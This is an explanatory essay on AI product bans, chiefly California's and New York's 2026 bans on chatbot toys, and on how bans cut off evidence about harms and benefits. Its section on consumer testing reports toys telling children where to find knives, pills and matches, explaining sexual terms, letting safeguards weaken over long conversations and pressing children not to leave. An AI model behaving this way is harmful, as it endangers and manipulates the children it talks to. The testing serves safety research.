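# AI product bans and the loss of evidence about harms and benefits

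## Which AI products have been banned, and what must be decided when a ban ends?

An AI product ban is a law that forbids people to make, sell or use a whole category of AI product, whatever safeguards a maker adds. Since about 2019, legislatures have passed such laws against police face recognition, software that reads emotions at work and in school, automated therapy and, most recently, toys that hold conversations with children. Some of these bans are permanent, while others are moratoria, which last for a stated period. A moratorium usually has a sunset clause, which repeals the law on a fixed date unless the legislature acts first.

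While a ban is in force, people stop using the product lawfully, and evidence about how it affects them stops accumulating. The legislature must later decide whether to renew the ban, replace it with rules or let it lapse, and by then it may know little more than it did when it passed the ban. Critics of bans consider this a serious drawback. Defenders reply that open sale seldom produces good evidence anyway, and that regulators can learn from foreign markets, similar products and experiments. How much evidence is lost depends largely on the ban's wording.

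### Two laws on chatbot toys

In September 2026 California banned stuffed animals, dolls and small robots that connect to the internet and use a large language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT, to reply to a child. New York banned the same kind of toy in November. Earlier talking toys worked from a script. Even Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015, which sent recordings of the child to a server, chose its answers from thousands of prewritten lines, according to *SB 867* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing. A language model has no such list and will try to answer almost anything. Giella's *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (2026) lists FoloToy's Kumma bear, Curio's plush toys and the Miko 3 robot among the toys that the New York law could affect. They cost about $100 to $300, and FoloToy markets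 its bear for children as young as three.

The full text of the California statute is in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), and the full text of the New York statute is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026) gives their effective dates.

| | California, SB 867 | New York, S9408A |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
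| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Ends | 1 January 2031 | February 2032, five years after taking effect |
| Toys covered | those for children under 16 | those for children of 12 and under |
| Who can sue | people whom a violation has injured | the attorney general, without proof of injury |
| Money at stake | actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | civil penalty of up to $15,000 per day for each violation |

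California bans manufacturing, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a "companion chatbot", possessing one with intent to sell it, or offering one to a retailer. The statute defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that talks in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to draw emotional responses. In June, when the age limit in the definition of a toy was 18, the Civil Justice Association of California complained that the definition could cover products that nobody thinks of as toys. Legislators later lowered the limit to 16. Retailers asked unsuccessfully to be liable only if they knowingly sold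 a banned toy.

New York's act bans manufacturing, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing or selling a "chatbot toy", a children's toy with a built-in AI companion. The act takes its definition of an AI companion from the state's existing rules for such services and its definition of a toy from federal product-safety law. The ban applies to online sellers as well as physical shops, according to *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026).

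Neither act covers companion chatbots on phones or tablets, so a nine-year-old in Buffalo may lose the talking bear but keep an app that runs on the same model. Other laws govern the apps. In October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a statute that bars 12 categories of chatbot feature for minors from January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

Neither act forbids a family to keep a toy it already owns, so toys that parents bought for Christmas 2026 remain legal in both states. California's statute bans possessing a toy only with intent to sell or exchange it, although GovBuddy's summary lists possession as banned.

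Neither act has a research exemption, which would let researchers make, hold or test a product that may not be sold. Because both acts forbid manufacture itself, a university team in either state that built a talking bear for an experiment would have no clause to rely on. Nor does either act let a maker get a product authorised by showing that it meets a standard, so a company that fixed every fault its critics had found could not apply for approval. Neither act funds a study, and the Californian bill carried no appropriation.

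### What the time was for

The sponsors of both laws presented them as pauses, but gave somewhat different reasons for pausing. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 867, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that four years would "allow time for us to modernize guardrails". In the California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, he called the bill a "pause button". The Senate voted for it unanimously and the Assembly by 74 to 1. The bill's outside sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now, wrote that both research and guardrails had lagged behind the toys, and that a moratorium would let policymakers and experts develop safety standards. On this account, California mainly lacked rules, which a state can draft with no AI toys on the market, although the rules may not be good ones.

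Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's moratorium on AI chatbot toys, said the pause would let "experts … study the impact on kids and create smart protections" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, 2026). But when he announced the idea in March, he said there was "no way in hell" that a teddy bear or a Barbie should have a chatbot in it (Route Fifty, *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids’ toys*, 2026). A legislator who holds that view has less use for a study.

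Still, the bill originally included a study. The New York State Senate's first print of *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), dated 10 March, gave the secretary of state, the commissioner of mental health, the attorney general and the head of the state's new digital office four years to report on the "potential risks and benefits" of chatbot toys. It listed fourteen topics and a catch-all. The topics included educational value, emotional dependency, the chance that a toy would replace human company, and effects at different stages of development. The officials were also to study how toys respond when a child seems to be in danger, what happens to the recordings, how companies induce families to pay for subscriptions, and whether parents use the parental controls. That last question would be hard to answer while shops could not sell the toys. The report would go to the governor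 and legislative leaders and onto a public website. Because the ban would run for five years, legislators would have had about a year between the report and the ban's expiry.

Later versions of the bill omit the study. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) includes all three Assembly versions, and only the first has a section headed "Interagency study". The Senate's reprint, S9408A, also lacks the section, and none of the reprints includes an explanation. According to FastDemocracy's *A 11144* (2026), the Assembly replaced its own bill with S9408A on 2 June.

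The same day, Gounardes's office issued the release quoted above, which describes a moratorium that would run while an interagency task force studied the risks. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, a trade summary, repeated the point. The bill that Gounardes introduced in March called for a study, but the version that the legislature passed in June did not, so anyone who followed the law through press releases would wrongly believe that New York had ordered one.

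*Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026) reports that Hochul signed S.9408A/A.11144B, the versions of the toy bill without the study. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature later revises it. The New York Law Journal describes these "chapter amendments" as permissible rewrites that governors seek in place of an outright veto. Such an amendment could restore the study, but reporters who covered the signing mentioned no agreement to change the bill. Gounardes again said that day that the pause gave the state time to study how the toys affect children. Two days later the Dispute Index listed the protections that New York would adopt during the moratorium as not yet known. As the law stands, the ban lasts five years and doesn't require the report that was meant to inform what happens when it ends. The legislature could still order a study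 when it returns in January 2027. The Toy Association, the industry's trade body, had opposed a moratorium and asked for "a study approach" instead.

### Other kinds of AI ban

Both toy laws ban a product. Other AI bans apply to a use, a buyer or a service, and that choice determines how much lawful use continues. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans uses. For example, an employer may not run software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but a company may sell similar software for other purposes. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance applies to a buyer. It stopped the city's own departments, including the police, from using face recognition, but private firms and other cities' police could continue using it. Illinois bans a service. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 forbids companies to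 offer therapy by AI but allows licensed therapists to use AI for supporting tasks. The Illinois act has no end date, whereas the EU requires the European Commission to review its list of prohibited practices every year. More toy bills may follow California's and New York's. According to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*, a member of Congress had introduced a federal ban by June 2026, and a Maryland bill that would have regulated the toys had died.

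### Four things to know before renewing

Suppose it is 2030 and California's ban is about to expire. Whether legislators should renew it, replace it with a safety standard or let it lapse depends on four quantities.

A *hazard* is something a product can do that could hurt someone, such as telling a child where the knives are. *Exposure* is how many people use a product, how often and for how long. The *harm rate* is the share of users who are worse off because they used the product. Some children who talk to a toy all afternoon were lonely before they got it, so their loneliness alone doesn't show that the toy harmed them. *Benefit* is the share of users who are better off because they used the product, and how much they gain.

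In 2026 the sponsors argued mainly from hazards that consumer groups had found by buying toys and asking them questions. Benefits got some attention, but less. *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), a comment to legislators from the Reason Foundation, a think tank, objected that the bill would keep potentially beneficial technology from children. Staff of the California Legislature granted that chatbots in general can, at their best, support learning, improve social skills or ease loneliness. Even R.J. Cross of the consumer group PIRG, whose tests the sponsors relied on, told Giella that there could be room for toys that are "really educational tools", but that the present ones are something else.

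Some invented figures show how the four fit together. Let *N* be the number of children who would use the toys if shops could sell them, *h* the harm rate, *H* the average damage to a child who is harmed, *b* the share of children who benefit and *B* their average gain. If the ban lapses, the net effect is

*N* × (*b* × *B* − *h* × *H*),

and renewal counts as zero, because under a ban nobody gains or loses from lawful use. (That leaves out whatever children do instead, which may be better or worse for them.) Take 100,000 children, of whom 10% benefit, and score each gain as 1 and each injury as 10. With a harm rate of 2% the sum comes to 100,000 × (0.1 − 0.2), or −10,000, and the ban should stay. With a harm rate of 0.2% it comes to +8,000, and the ban should go. A tester who had shown that the toys *can* give dangerous answers would have seen the same thing in both cases.

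Exposure cannot change the sign of that sum if it only multiplies harms and benefits equally, but it matters in two other ways. A child who plays for two hours a day may have quite different values of *h* and *b* from one who plays for ten minutes a week. A safety standard also costs money to write and enforce, however few children use the toys. If a standard cut the harm rate from 2% to 0.5%, lawful sale under it would be worth +5,000. With a fixed cost of 3,000 on the same scale, the standard would be better than renewing the ban. If only 20,000 children would ever use the toys, the gain would fall to 1,000 and renewing the ban would be better.

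Whether a standard could work at all depends on the type of hazard. An engineer can probably stop a toy from discussing matches, but it is much less clear what anyone could do about a child's attachment to a toy sold for acting like a friend, other than make a different toy.

### What happens if nobody acts

A ban with a sunset clause ends unless legislators act. California's toy ban repeals itself on 1 January 2031, making the toys lawful again that day. The state's general rules for companion chatbots would still apply, but there would be no standard written for toys unless the legislature had passed one by then. In Illinois, by contrast, AI therapy stays illegal until legislators vote to change the law. When there is too little evidence to win over a majority, the outcome therefore depends on whether the original law included a sunset clause. Supporters of the toy bans will have to win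 a vote in each state to extend them.

The time for learning is also shorter than the ban. Gounardes's release says that lawmakers can decide whether to extend the ban or permit sales once the five years are up, but an extension after expiry would leave a gap in which shops could sell. Ordinary Californian bills take effect the January after they pass, as SB 867 did after its final vote on 31 August 2026. A renewal on the same calendar would have to pass by the end of August 2030, three years and eight months after California's ban begins. New York's legislature does most of its work between January and June, so 2031 is its last full session before the ban there expires in February 2032.

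## What evidence does a ban cut off, and what does it leave?

Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argued against California's AI toy ban in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026), published five days before the final vote. He granted that legislators had good reason to worry about the toys and that researchers had very little data on them. Supporters of the bill said that a moratorium would allow time for research, but Hinduja replied that the research needs children who use the toys at home. An afternoon in a laboratory can show how a child responds to a talking bear, but not how a year of ordinary use affects a child's development, and a sales ban stops that use. He concluded that people would know about as much in 2031 as they did in 2026.

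A ban cuts off some kinds of evidence more than others. Under a ban, a tester can still find a hazard with one toy and some patience. But to estimate exposure, the harm rate or the benefit, researchers need many people using the product over a long time, which a ban prevents.

### What happens to each source

A ban cuts off user counts early. A chatbot toy needs a server connection to answer a child, so its maker knows roughly how many toys are in use and for how long. After a state's ban takes effect, the maker gains no new users there. Toys bought earlier keep connecting, but their number falls as they break, children outgrow them and companies close their servers.

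A ban reduces the number of incident reports because fewer people use the product. Parents complain to the shop, the maker or the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, which collects reports from the public about dangerous products. These reports could never be used to measure how often a product causes harm, since most people who have a bad experience don't file one. They are useful because they can reveal hazards that no tester thought to look for.

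Lawsuits over earlier injuries continue for a while after a ban, and a court can order a company to hand over its internal test results and complaints. In California the time limit on a child's injury claim generally starts to run only when the child turns 18, so a child hurt by a toy at age five in 2026 could still sue in 2040. Suits over breaches of the ban will produce less evidence about harm. In New York, the state can win without proof of injury, so a sales receipt can decide a case without anybody examining a child. An injured Californian's suit over an illegally sold toy could produce better evidence.

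Company logs are the richest source and the easiest to lose. Hinduja describes a responsible toy as one that records every conversation, shows the parent a transcript and deletes it after 90 days. Deletion protects the family, but conversations from the last Christmas before a ban would be gone by spring. A legislature that wanted to consult them in 2030 would have to arrange in 2027 for someone to keep them, or at least a summary.

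Surveys work only when enough people have used the product. Hinduja and his colleague Justin Patchin asked a national sample of American teenagers about conversational chatbots. Three in five had used one, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience, such as manipulation or encouragement towards self-harm. Some of those teenagers may still be better off for having had the chatbot. If 5% of families own a chatbot toy, a survey of 1,000 parents would include about 50 owners, which is enough for a rough picture. If a ban cuts ownership to 0.5%, the same survey would include about five.

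A ban on AI toys can make it harder to recruit families for long studies than for short ones. Researchers at the University of Cambridge watched 14 young children play with one of the leading AI toys. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, described itself as a happy little bot and changed the subject. A study like that needs a toy and some willing parents. A study of a year's use needs families who already own toys, or researchers who can give them out, and New York's ban on distribution might apply to those researchers. Families who bought toys before the ban could still take part, but a child who is four in 2026 will be eight in 2030, too old for a study of four-year-olds.

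The effect on research funding is harder to predict. A foundation may hesitate to fund research on a product that local families cannot buy, though a law with an expiry date also gives funders a reason to support studies before it expires. The research also remains relevant to national funders while most states still allow the toys.

Improved versions are the last source of evidence, and the one Hinduja relies on most. After PIRG reported that FoloToy's Kumma bear had told a child where to find knives and had talked about sex, the company withdrew the bear and audited it, and OpenAI suspended the developer. When the bear returned, it no longer explained how to start a fire or held sexual conversations. The repair took weeks and happened without a ban. But PIRG had also found that the original bear's safeguards held at first and failed as a conversation went on. Only long use will show whether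 the repaired bear's safeguards last through months of play, and under a ban no child in the state will use it for that long. Any evidence that survives a ban will also become outdated, because in 2030 legislators will be judging toys that run on models nobody has built yet.

Hinduja adds that a ban removes any reason to invest in safety, because it treats careful and careless makers alike. That goes too far when only two states have bans, because a company that sells AI teddy bears in Texas still faces scrutiny from PIRG. The claim would be closer to the truth if Congress passed a national ban.

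### What can be said about people who never used the product

In statistics, *selective observation* means that an outcome is observed only for the cases a decision-maker allowed. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) give bail, loans and hiring as examples in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends to them.

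For the toys, let *Y* be 1 if using the toy would harm a particular child, and 0 if not. Let *D* be 1 if the child has the toy, which takes both a law that allows the sale and a parent who buys. The harm rate if every child had the toy is then

P(*Y* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1) × P(*D* = 1) + P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 0) × P(*D* = 0).

Here P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1) is the harm rate among children who have the toy. Good records would supply every term except P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 0), the rate at which the toy would harm children who don't have it. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, proposed substituting the lowest and highest values the unknown term could take and reporting the range between the two results. In his example, from a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis, interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and could find only 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home.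 The share with a home was therefore between 20% (21 of 106), if none of the missing men had found one, and 59% (63 of 106), if all of them had.

Suppose that 5% of children have the toy and that it harms 2% of them. The observed harm is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1% of all children. If every child had the toy, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0.1%, if it would harm none of the other 95%, to 95.1%, if it would harm all of them. The range is 95 percentage points wide because 95% of children don't have the toy. If a ban removes the toy from every home, P(*D* = 1), the share of children who have it, is zero and the range runs from 0 to 100%.

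In the invented figures used earlier, where 10% of children benefited and an injury counted ten times as much as a gain, the toys did more harm than good once the harm rate passed 1%. Worst-case reasoning could show that the rate was above 1% if slightly more than half of all children had the toy and it harmed 2% of those who had it. To show that the rate was below 1%, more than 99% of children would need to have the toy, with almost no injuries, and even a very popular product would not reach that many.

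These calculations assume that someone can tell which children the toy has harmed. Usually nobody can, because some lonely owners were lonely before they got the toy, and that adds another unknown. Without any assumptions, the range of possible effects of a product on a yes-or-no outcome is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero, whether 5% of people use it, half of them or nobody. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such ranges "often uninteresting from a practical perspective", and notes that Cochran applied the idea to surveys with missing answers in 1953 but abandoned it as too conservative.

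Few analysts stop at this worst-case arithmetic, in which a ban seems to remove almost no evidence because the range for the harm rate grows only from 95 points to 100. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes the usual procedure, which is to begin with what the data alone show, then add assumptions and report how far each one narrows the range. The table applies this procedure to the toys.

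| Assumption about children without the toy | Harm rate if 5% have the toy and it harms 2% of them | Harm rate if nobody has the toy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% to 95.1% | 0 to 100% |
| It would harm them no more often than it harms owners | 0.1% to 2% | 0 to 100% |
| It would harm them between a third as often and three times as often as owners | 0.7% to 5.8% | 0 to 100% |
| It would harm them exactly as often as owners | 2% | 0 to 100% |

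Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If parents buy the toys mainly for lonely children, and lonely children are the easiest to hurt, the toy would probably do less harm to other children. If the first buyers are attentive parents who can spend $200 on a bear and who read the transcripts, it would probably do more harm to other children. Researchers could debate these possibilities and perhaps check them. The right-hand column never changes because each assumption compares other children with owners, and a complete ban leaves no owners to compare them with, so researchers can't use even reasonable assumptions to estimate harm.

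One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that the people who refused were right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff choose which calls to investigate and the county learns little about the rest. A computer model can learn nothing about a group whose outcomes are missing from its data unless someone adds an assumption. The paper's assumption is that when staff almost always turn down a certain kind of call, they are probably right, so the model may treat their decision as the outcome. Applied to toys, this would make the California Senate's 39–0 vote evidence that the toys are harmful. But the paper applies the assumption only to knowledgeable experts, and legislators who voted before anyone had measured a harm rate don't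 qualify. It also leaves for later the case in which people agree because they share a mistake.

Disagreement between decision-makers is more useful. Courts often assign defendants to judges more or less at random, so a person jailed by a strict judge might have gone free under a lenient one. Chen and colleagues use the lenient judge's cases to help show what would have happened if the strict judge had released more people. States can be compared in the same way. Suppose that in a permissive state 40% of children have the toy and it harms 3% of them, which gives a range of 1.2% to 61.2%. If children in the two states are alike, the true rate lies inside both states' ranges, and California can use the narrower one. That is a strong assumption, because nobody assigns families to states at random. The method also needs some state to keep allowing the toys. A state with a ban adds no evidence,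 so each further ban leaves less for every state to use.

### Mistakes that have no victims

Drug regulators have long had better evidence about the harms of drugs they approve than about the harms of keeping drugs off the market. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, and in 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug works before a company could sell it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new rule had sharply cut the number of new drugs and had cost patients more than it saved them. If he was right, few of those patients could have known it, because the drugs that would have helped them never reached the market. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter later explained the caution of the Food and Drug Administration partly by its concern for its reputation. When the agency approves a dangerous drug, the victims can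 be identified and the damage is hard to undo, whereas the people harmed by a delay in approving a good drug mostly appear only in statistical estimates.

The people harmed by a delay in drug approval are not always anonymous. In the late 1980s, AIDS patients knew which drugs they were waiting for and protested outside the FDA's headquarters. Carpenter found that the FDA moved faster on drugs for diseases with rich patient groups and heavy press coverage.

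The same pattern appears in the earlier toy example, where 100,000 children would use the toys, the harm rate is 0.2% and the ban should be lifted. If shops can sell the toys, 200 children are harmed, and their parents can testify at a hearing. Under the ban, 10,000 children miss out on a toy that would have helped them, and neither they nor their parents will ever know who they are. At the renewal hearing, almost nobody could say from experience that the ban was a mistake, except some families who bought a toy before it began.

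This asymmetry applies only to harm that people can see and trace, such as a burn to a child who learned from a toy bear how to strike a match. If a toy slowly made children worse at getting on with other children, their parents would have little reason to blame it, so a product on open sale would have invisible victims too.

A ban also makes a lack of complaints easy to misread. Suppose that in 2030 California has received no complaints about chatbot toys for three years. The ban's supporters could truthfully say that the toys were hurting very few children, but that wouldn't show that lawful toys would have hurt many. If 500 toys are still in use and one harmed family in ten complains, a harm rate of 2% would lead the state to expect one complaint, with about a 37% chance of receiving none. At a harm rate of 0.2%, the chance of receiving none is about 90%. Receiving no complaints is therefore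 about two and a half times as likely at the lower harm rate, which is only weak evidence that the toys are safer. With 100,000 toys in use, the state would expect 200 complaints at the higher rate and 20 at the lower, and could tell the two apart.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn of a similar problem in the documents that AI regulators require. A company that tests a bail or lending algorithm only on people who received bail or a loan may overstate the algorithm's accuracy, and its documents can leave out what the refused people would have done, which is the outcome that matters most for policy.

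### What Italy's block of ChatGPT measured

Researchers can also study what happens when a product is taken away. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there in response, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The service came back four weeks later. The order applied to one company, so it wasn't a full product ban, and Italians could still use other chatbots and GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes programmers' code. But it cut off many existing users almost overnight, while users in neighbouring countries kept access.

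The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky treated the block as a natural experiment, a comparison made possible by an event that no researcher arranged. Programmers store their work on the website GitHub, which records the time of every public change, so the two had a daily record of output before and during the block. They subtracted the change in other countries' output from the change in Italians' output over the same days, so that a slowdown affecting everybody, such as a quiet week before Easter, would not be mistaken for an effect of the block.

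*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which presented their first results, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. That figure covers only releases, meaning finished versions of a program that a developer publishes, and only developers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day about 2.4% of these developers published a release, and the block cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity didn't change measurably, and the drop in releases had disappeared by the third business day.

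*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first paper and changed its main result. The study covered more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. There was no significant effect on overall output, though Italians closed fewer issues (bug reports and tasks). Italians who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. The ChatGPT of early 2023 may have given beginners faulty code that they were slow to notice and repair, or it may have distracted them.

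*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same block and reached a different conclusion. It compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut developers' output by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4%. When access returned, Italians reviewed and discussed one another's code 9.6% more. Beginners gained the most output from ChatGPT in this study, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that it held them back.

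Four days may be too short to show what a programmer loses, because software projects take weeks. Over a longer window, anything else peculiar to Italy that spring would count as an effect of the block, because only one country lost access. The longer study is the better guide to a lasting loss, but the conflict over beginners is unresolved, and both teams measured a much weaker ChatGPT than today's. This is about as favourable a case for research as a ban is likely to offer, with thousands of users, a sudden start and a detailed public record, yet the researchers still disagree about who lost from it.

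The block also showed how much people wanted the product. The 2023 paper estimates its effect on Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide the country a user is connecting from. Italy's score on Google's search index for the topic was 52 points higher on the first working day of the block than it would otherwise have been, and 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%. A count of users in Italy would miss people who reached ChatGPT through a VPN, so Kreitmeir and Raschky reasoned that the true effect of losing access was larger than their figures suggest. Similarly, a count in New York would miss a talking bear that a parent from Buffalo drove to Pennsylvania to buy.

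None of these studies measured what the Garante was worried about. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (12 April 2023) set the conditions for the service's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, find a proper legal basis for training on that data, let people correct or delete false information about themselves, and ask users their age. It also had until the end of September to set up a system to keep out children under 13 and teenagers without parental consent. Code on GitHub can't show whether a 12-year-old had a disturbing conversation or whether OpenAI had misused somebody's data.

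The regulator learned about those matters by investigating the company. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis and had lacked proper age checks, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court annulled the decision in March 2026 on jurisdiction alone, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the rules. Such an investigation requires legal powers over a company and its documents, which a government can have whether or not the product is on sale.

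Researchers will learn less from California's toy ban than from Italy's block. Families may keep the toys they have, so no child will lose one on 1 January 2027, and no website keeps a public daily record of children's wellbeing. A researcher could compare Californian children with children elsewhere a few years later, but the effect across all children would be very small. If 5% of children would have had the toy and it would have made 2% of those children lonely, the ban lowers the share of lonely children in the state by 0.1 percentage points. If the toy would instead have relieved the loneliness of 10% of those children, the ban raises the share by 0.5 points. A survey of 10,000 children that finds 20% of them lonely has a standard error of 0.4 points, so it could not reliably detect either change.

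## Would leaving the product on sale have produced the evidence?

Critics who say that a ban destroys evidence assume that lawful sale would have produced some. The short history of chatbot toys allows a rough check. Curio announced its talking rocket in December 2023, so American families had about three years to buy such toys before California's ban. Two years after the announcement, senators complained of a "lack of research" on the toys in a letter that the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025) published, and Hinduja made the same complaint in August 2026. Consumer groups had found many hazards by then, but nobody had learned how often the toys caused harm or what benefit they had.

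### What the testers found

PIRG, the group whose tests the sponsors relied on, began with four toys that it bought like any other customer. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for three of them, because the fourth, a $97 plastic robot, could not stay connected to the internet. The testers asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, brought up sex, drugs and violence, and said they had to leave. On the two toys with an age setting, they set the user's age to five.

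| | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | FoloToy's Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | stuffed rocket, $99, for ages 3 to 12 | robot with a screen, $199, for ages 5 to 10 | teddy bear, $99, no stated age at the time |
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | plastic bags | plastic bags, matches | knives, pills, matches, plastic bags |
| Adult topics in long conversations | kept to its limits | remembered too little to hold a long conversation | discussed sex in detail and raised new topics itself |
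| When the tester wanted to leave | sometimes suggested another game | sometimes objected or played a music video | said goodbye |

In short exchanges all three toys usually dodged the adult topics, but they differed in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In one, a researcher who had been chatting with Kumma about a children's cartoon mentioned a sexual term. Kumma explained it, listed varieties and asked which sounded most fun. In other conversations it brought up sexual role play between teachers and students, and between parents and children. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model Kumma used by default, had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over long exchanges. Miko 3 avoided the problem because it retained almost nothing from one question to the next. However, it misheard its own name as the title of a violent video game and started talking about the game.

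Kumma gave its best-known answer, a step-by-step guide to lighting a match, after the testers had switched the bear from GPT-4o to a model by the French company Mistral. The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly attributes the match instructions to GPT-4o. It also classes the episode as direct harm to children, though the tests established only a hazard. The people who heard these answers were adult researchers, and Murray and colleagues thought it unlikely that a child would ask the sexual questions in the same way.

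Other testers have produced percentages, but these aren't harm rates. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers Miko 3 and two plush toys, and Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 27% of the responses were unsuitable for children. That figure depends on what the testers chose to ask, so children at home might get unsuitable answers far less often, or more often.

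PIRG's tests did produce one finding about exposure. Miko's app shows parents how long a child has used the robot, but in a week when the testers used it for over an hour, the app showed 19 minutes. A survey that relied on the app would have missed more than two-thirds of the use that week.

### What happened to the bear

FoloToy announced that it was suspending sales when PIRG published its results in November 2025, but AFP found the bear still on sale for $99 on the company's website during the suspension. By then it ran on a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Futurism reported that FoloToy had officially resumed sales by the end of the month and that buyers could choose OpenAI models again. In December, the repaired bear passed PIRG's retest on matches and sexual topics, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

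A year later PIRG tested seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. Miko 3 had also improved. It protested less when testers ended a conversation, and parents could switch the chatbot off, according to Giella (2026) in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*.

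Hinduja treats the Kumma episode as proof that scrutiny works without a ban, and so far the record supports him on that bear but not on the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker sells for children as young as three. After PIRG criticised the bunny in 2025, Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review". In 2026 it again gave sexually explicit answers and explained where to look for bleach and knives. A newcomer, the $120 GoLabs AI Panda, listed ten places to find knives and explained how to light a match. Both toys' filters weakened as conversations went on, the fault PIRG had publicised a year earlier. FoloToy also had an unusual reason to act quickly, because its main supplier had cut it off, though the ByteDance chatbot shows how easily a toymaker can find another.

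Not every test needed a toy from a shop. *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (da Costa) reports that PIRG's researchers built their own simulated AI teddy bears in about 15 minutes. But the makers had something to lose because their toys were on sale. After the 2026 report, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026).

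By 3 December Amazon had gone further and removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko, whose robot had just done better in the tests. Sellers of AI toys now need Amazon's approval in advance and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. The children's advocacy group Fairplay, which had campaigned for the removals, complained that nobody outside Amazon knows how it will decide. Amazon will also hold the results of any tests it runs before listing toys.

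### Cigarettes and social media

Cigarettes were on open sale throughout the twentieth century, and researchers learned by studying smokers that cigarettes kill. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung-cancer patients in British hospitals with 709 other patients, and found more heavy smokers among those with cancer. They then asked tens of thousands of British doctors about their smoking and counted the deaths. In 1956 they reported that men who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at more than twenty times the rate of non-smokers.

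The tobacco companies could dispute this but not hide it, because smokers know roughly how much they smoke and doctors record what people die of. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 the cigarette companies told readers of more than 400 newspapers that there was no proof smoking caused the disease.

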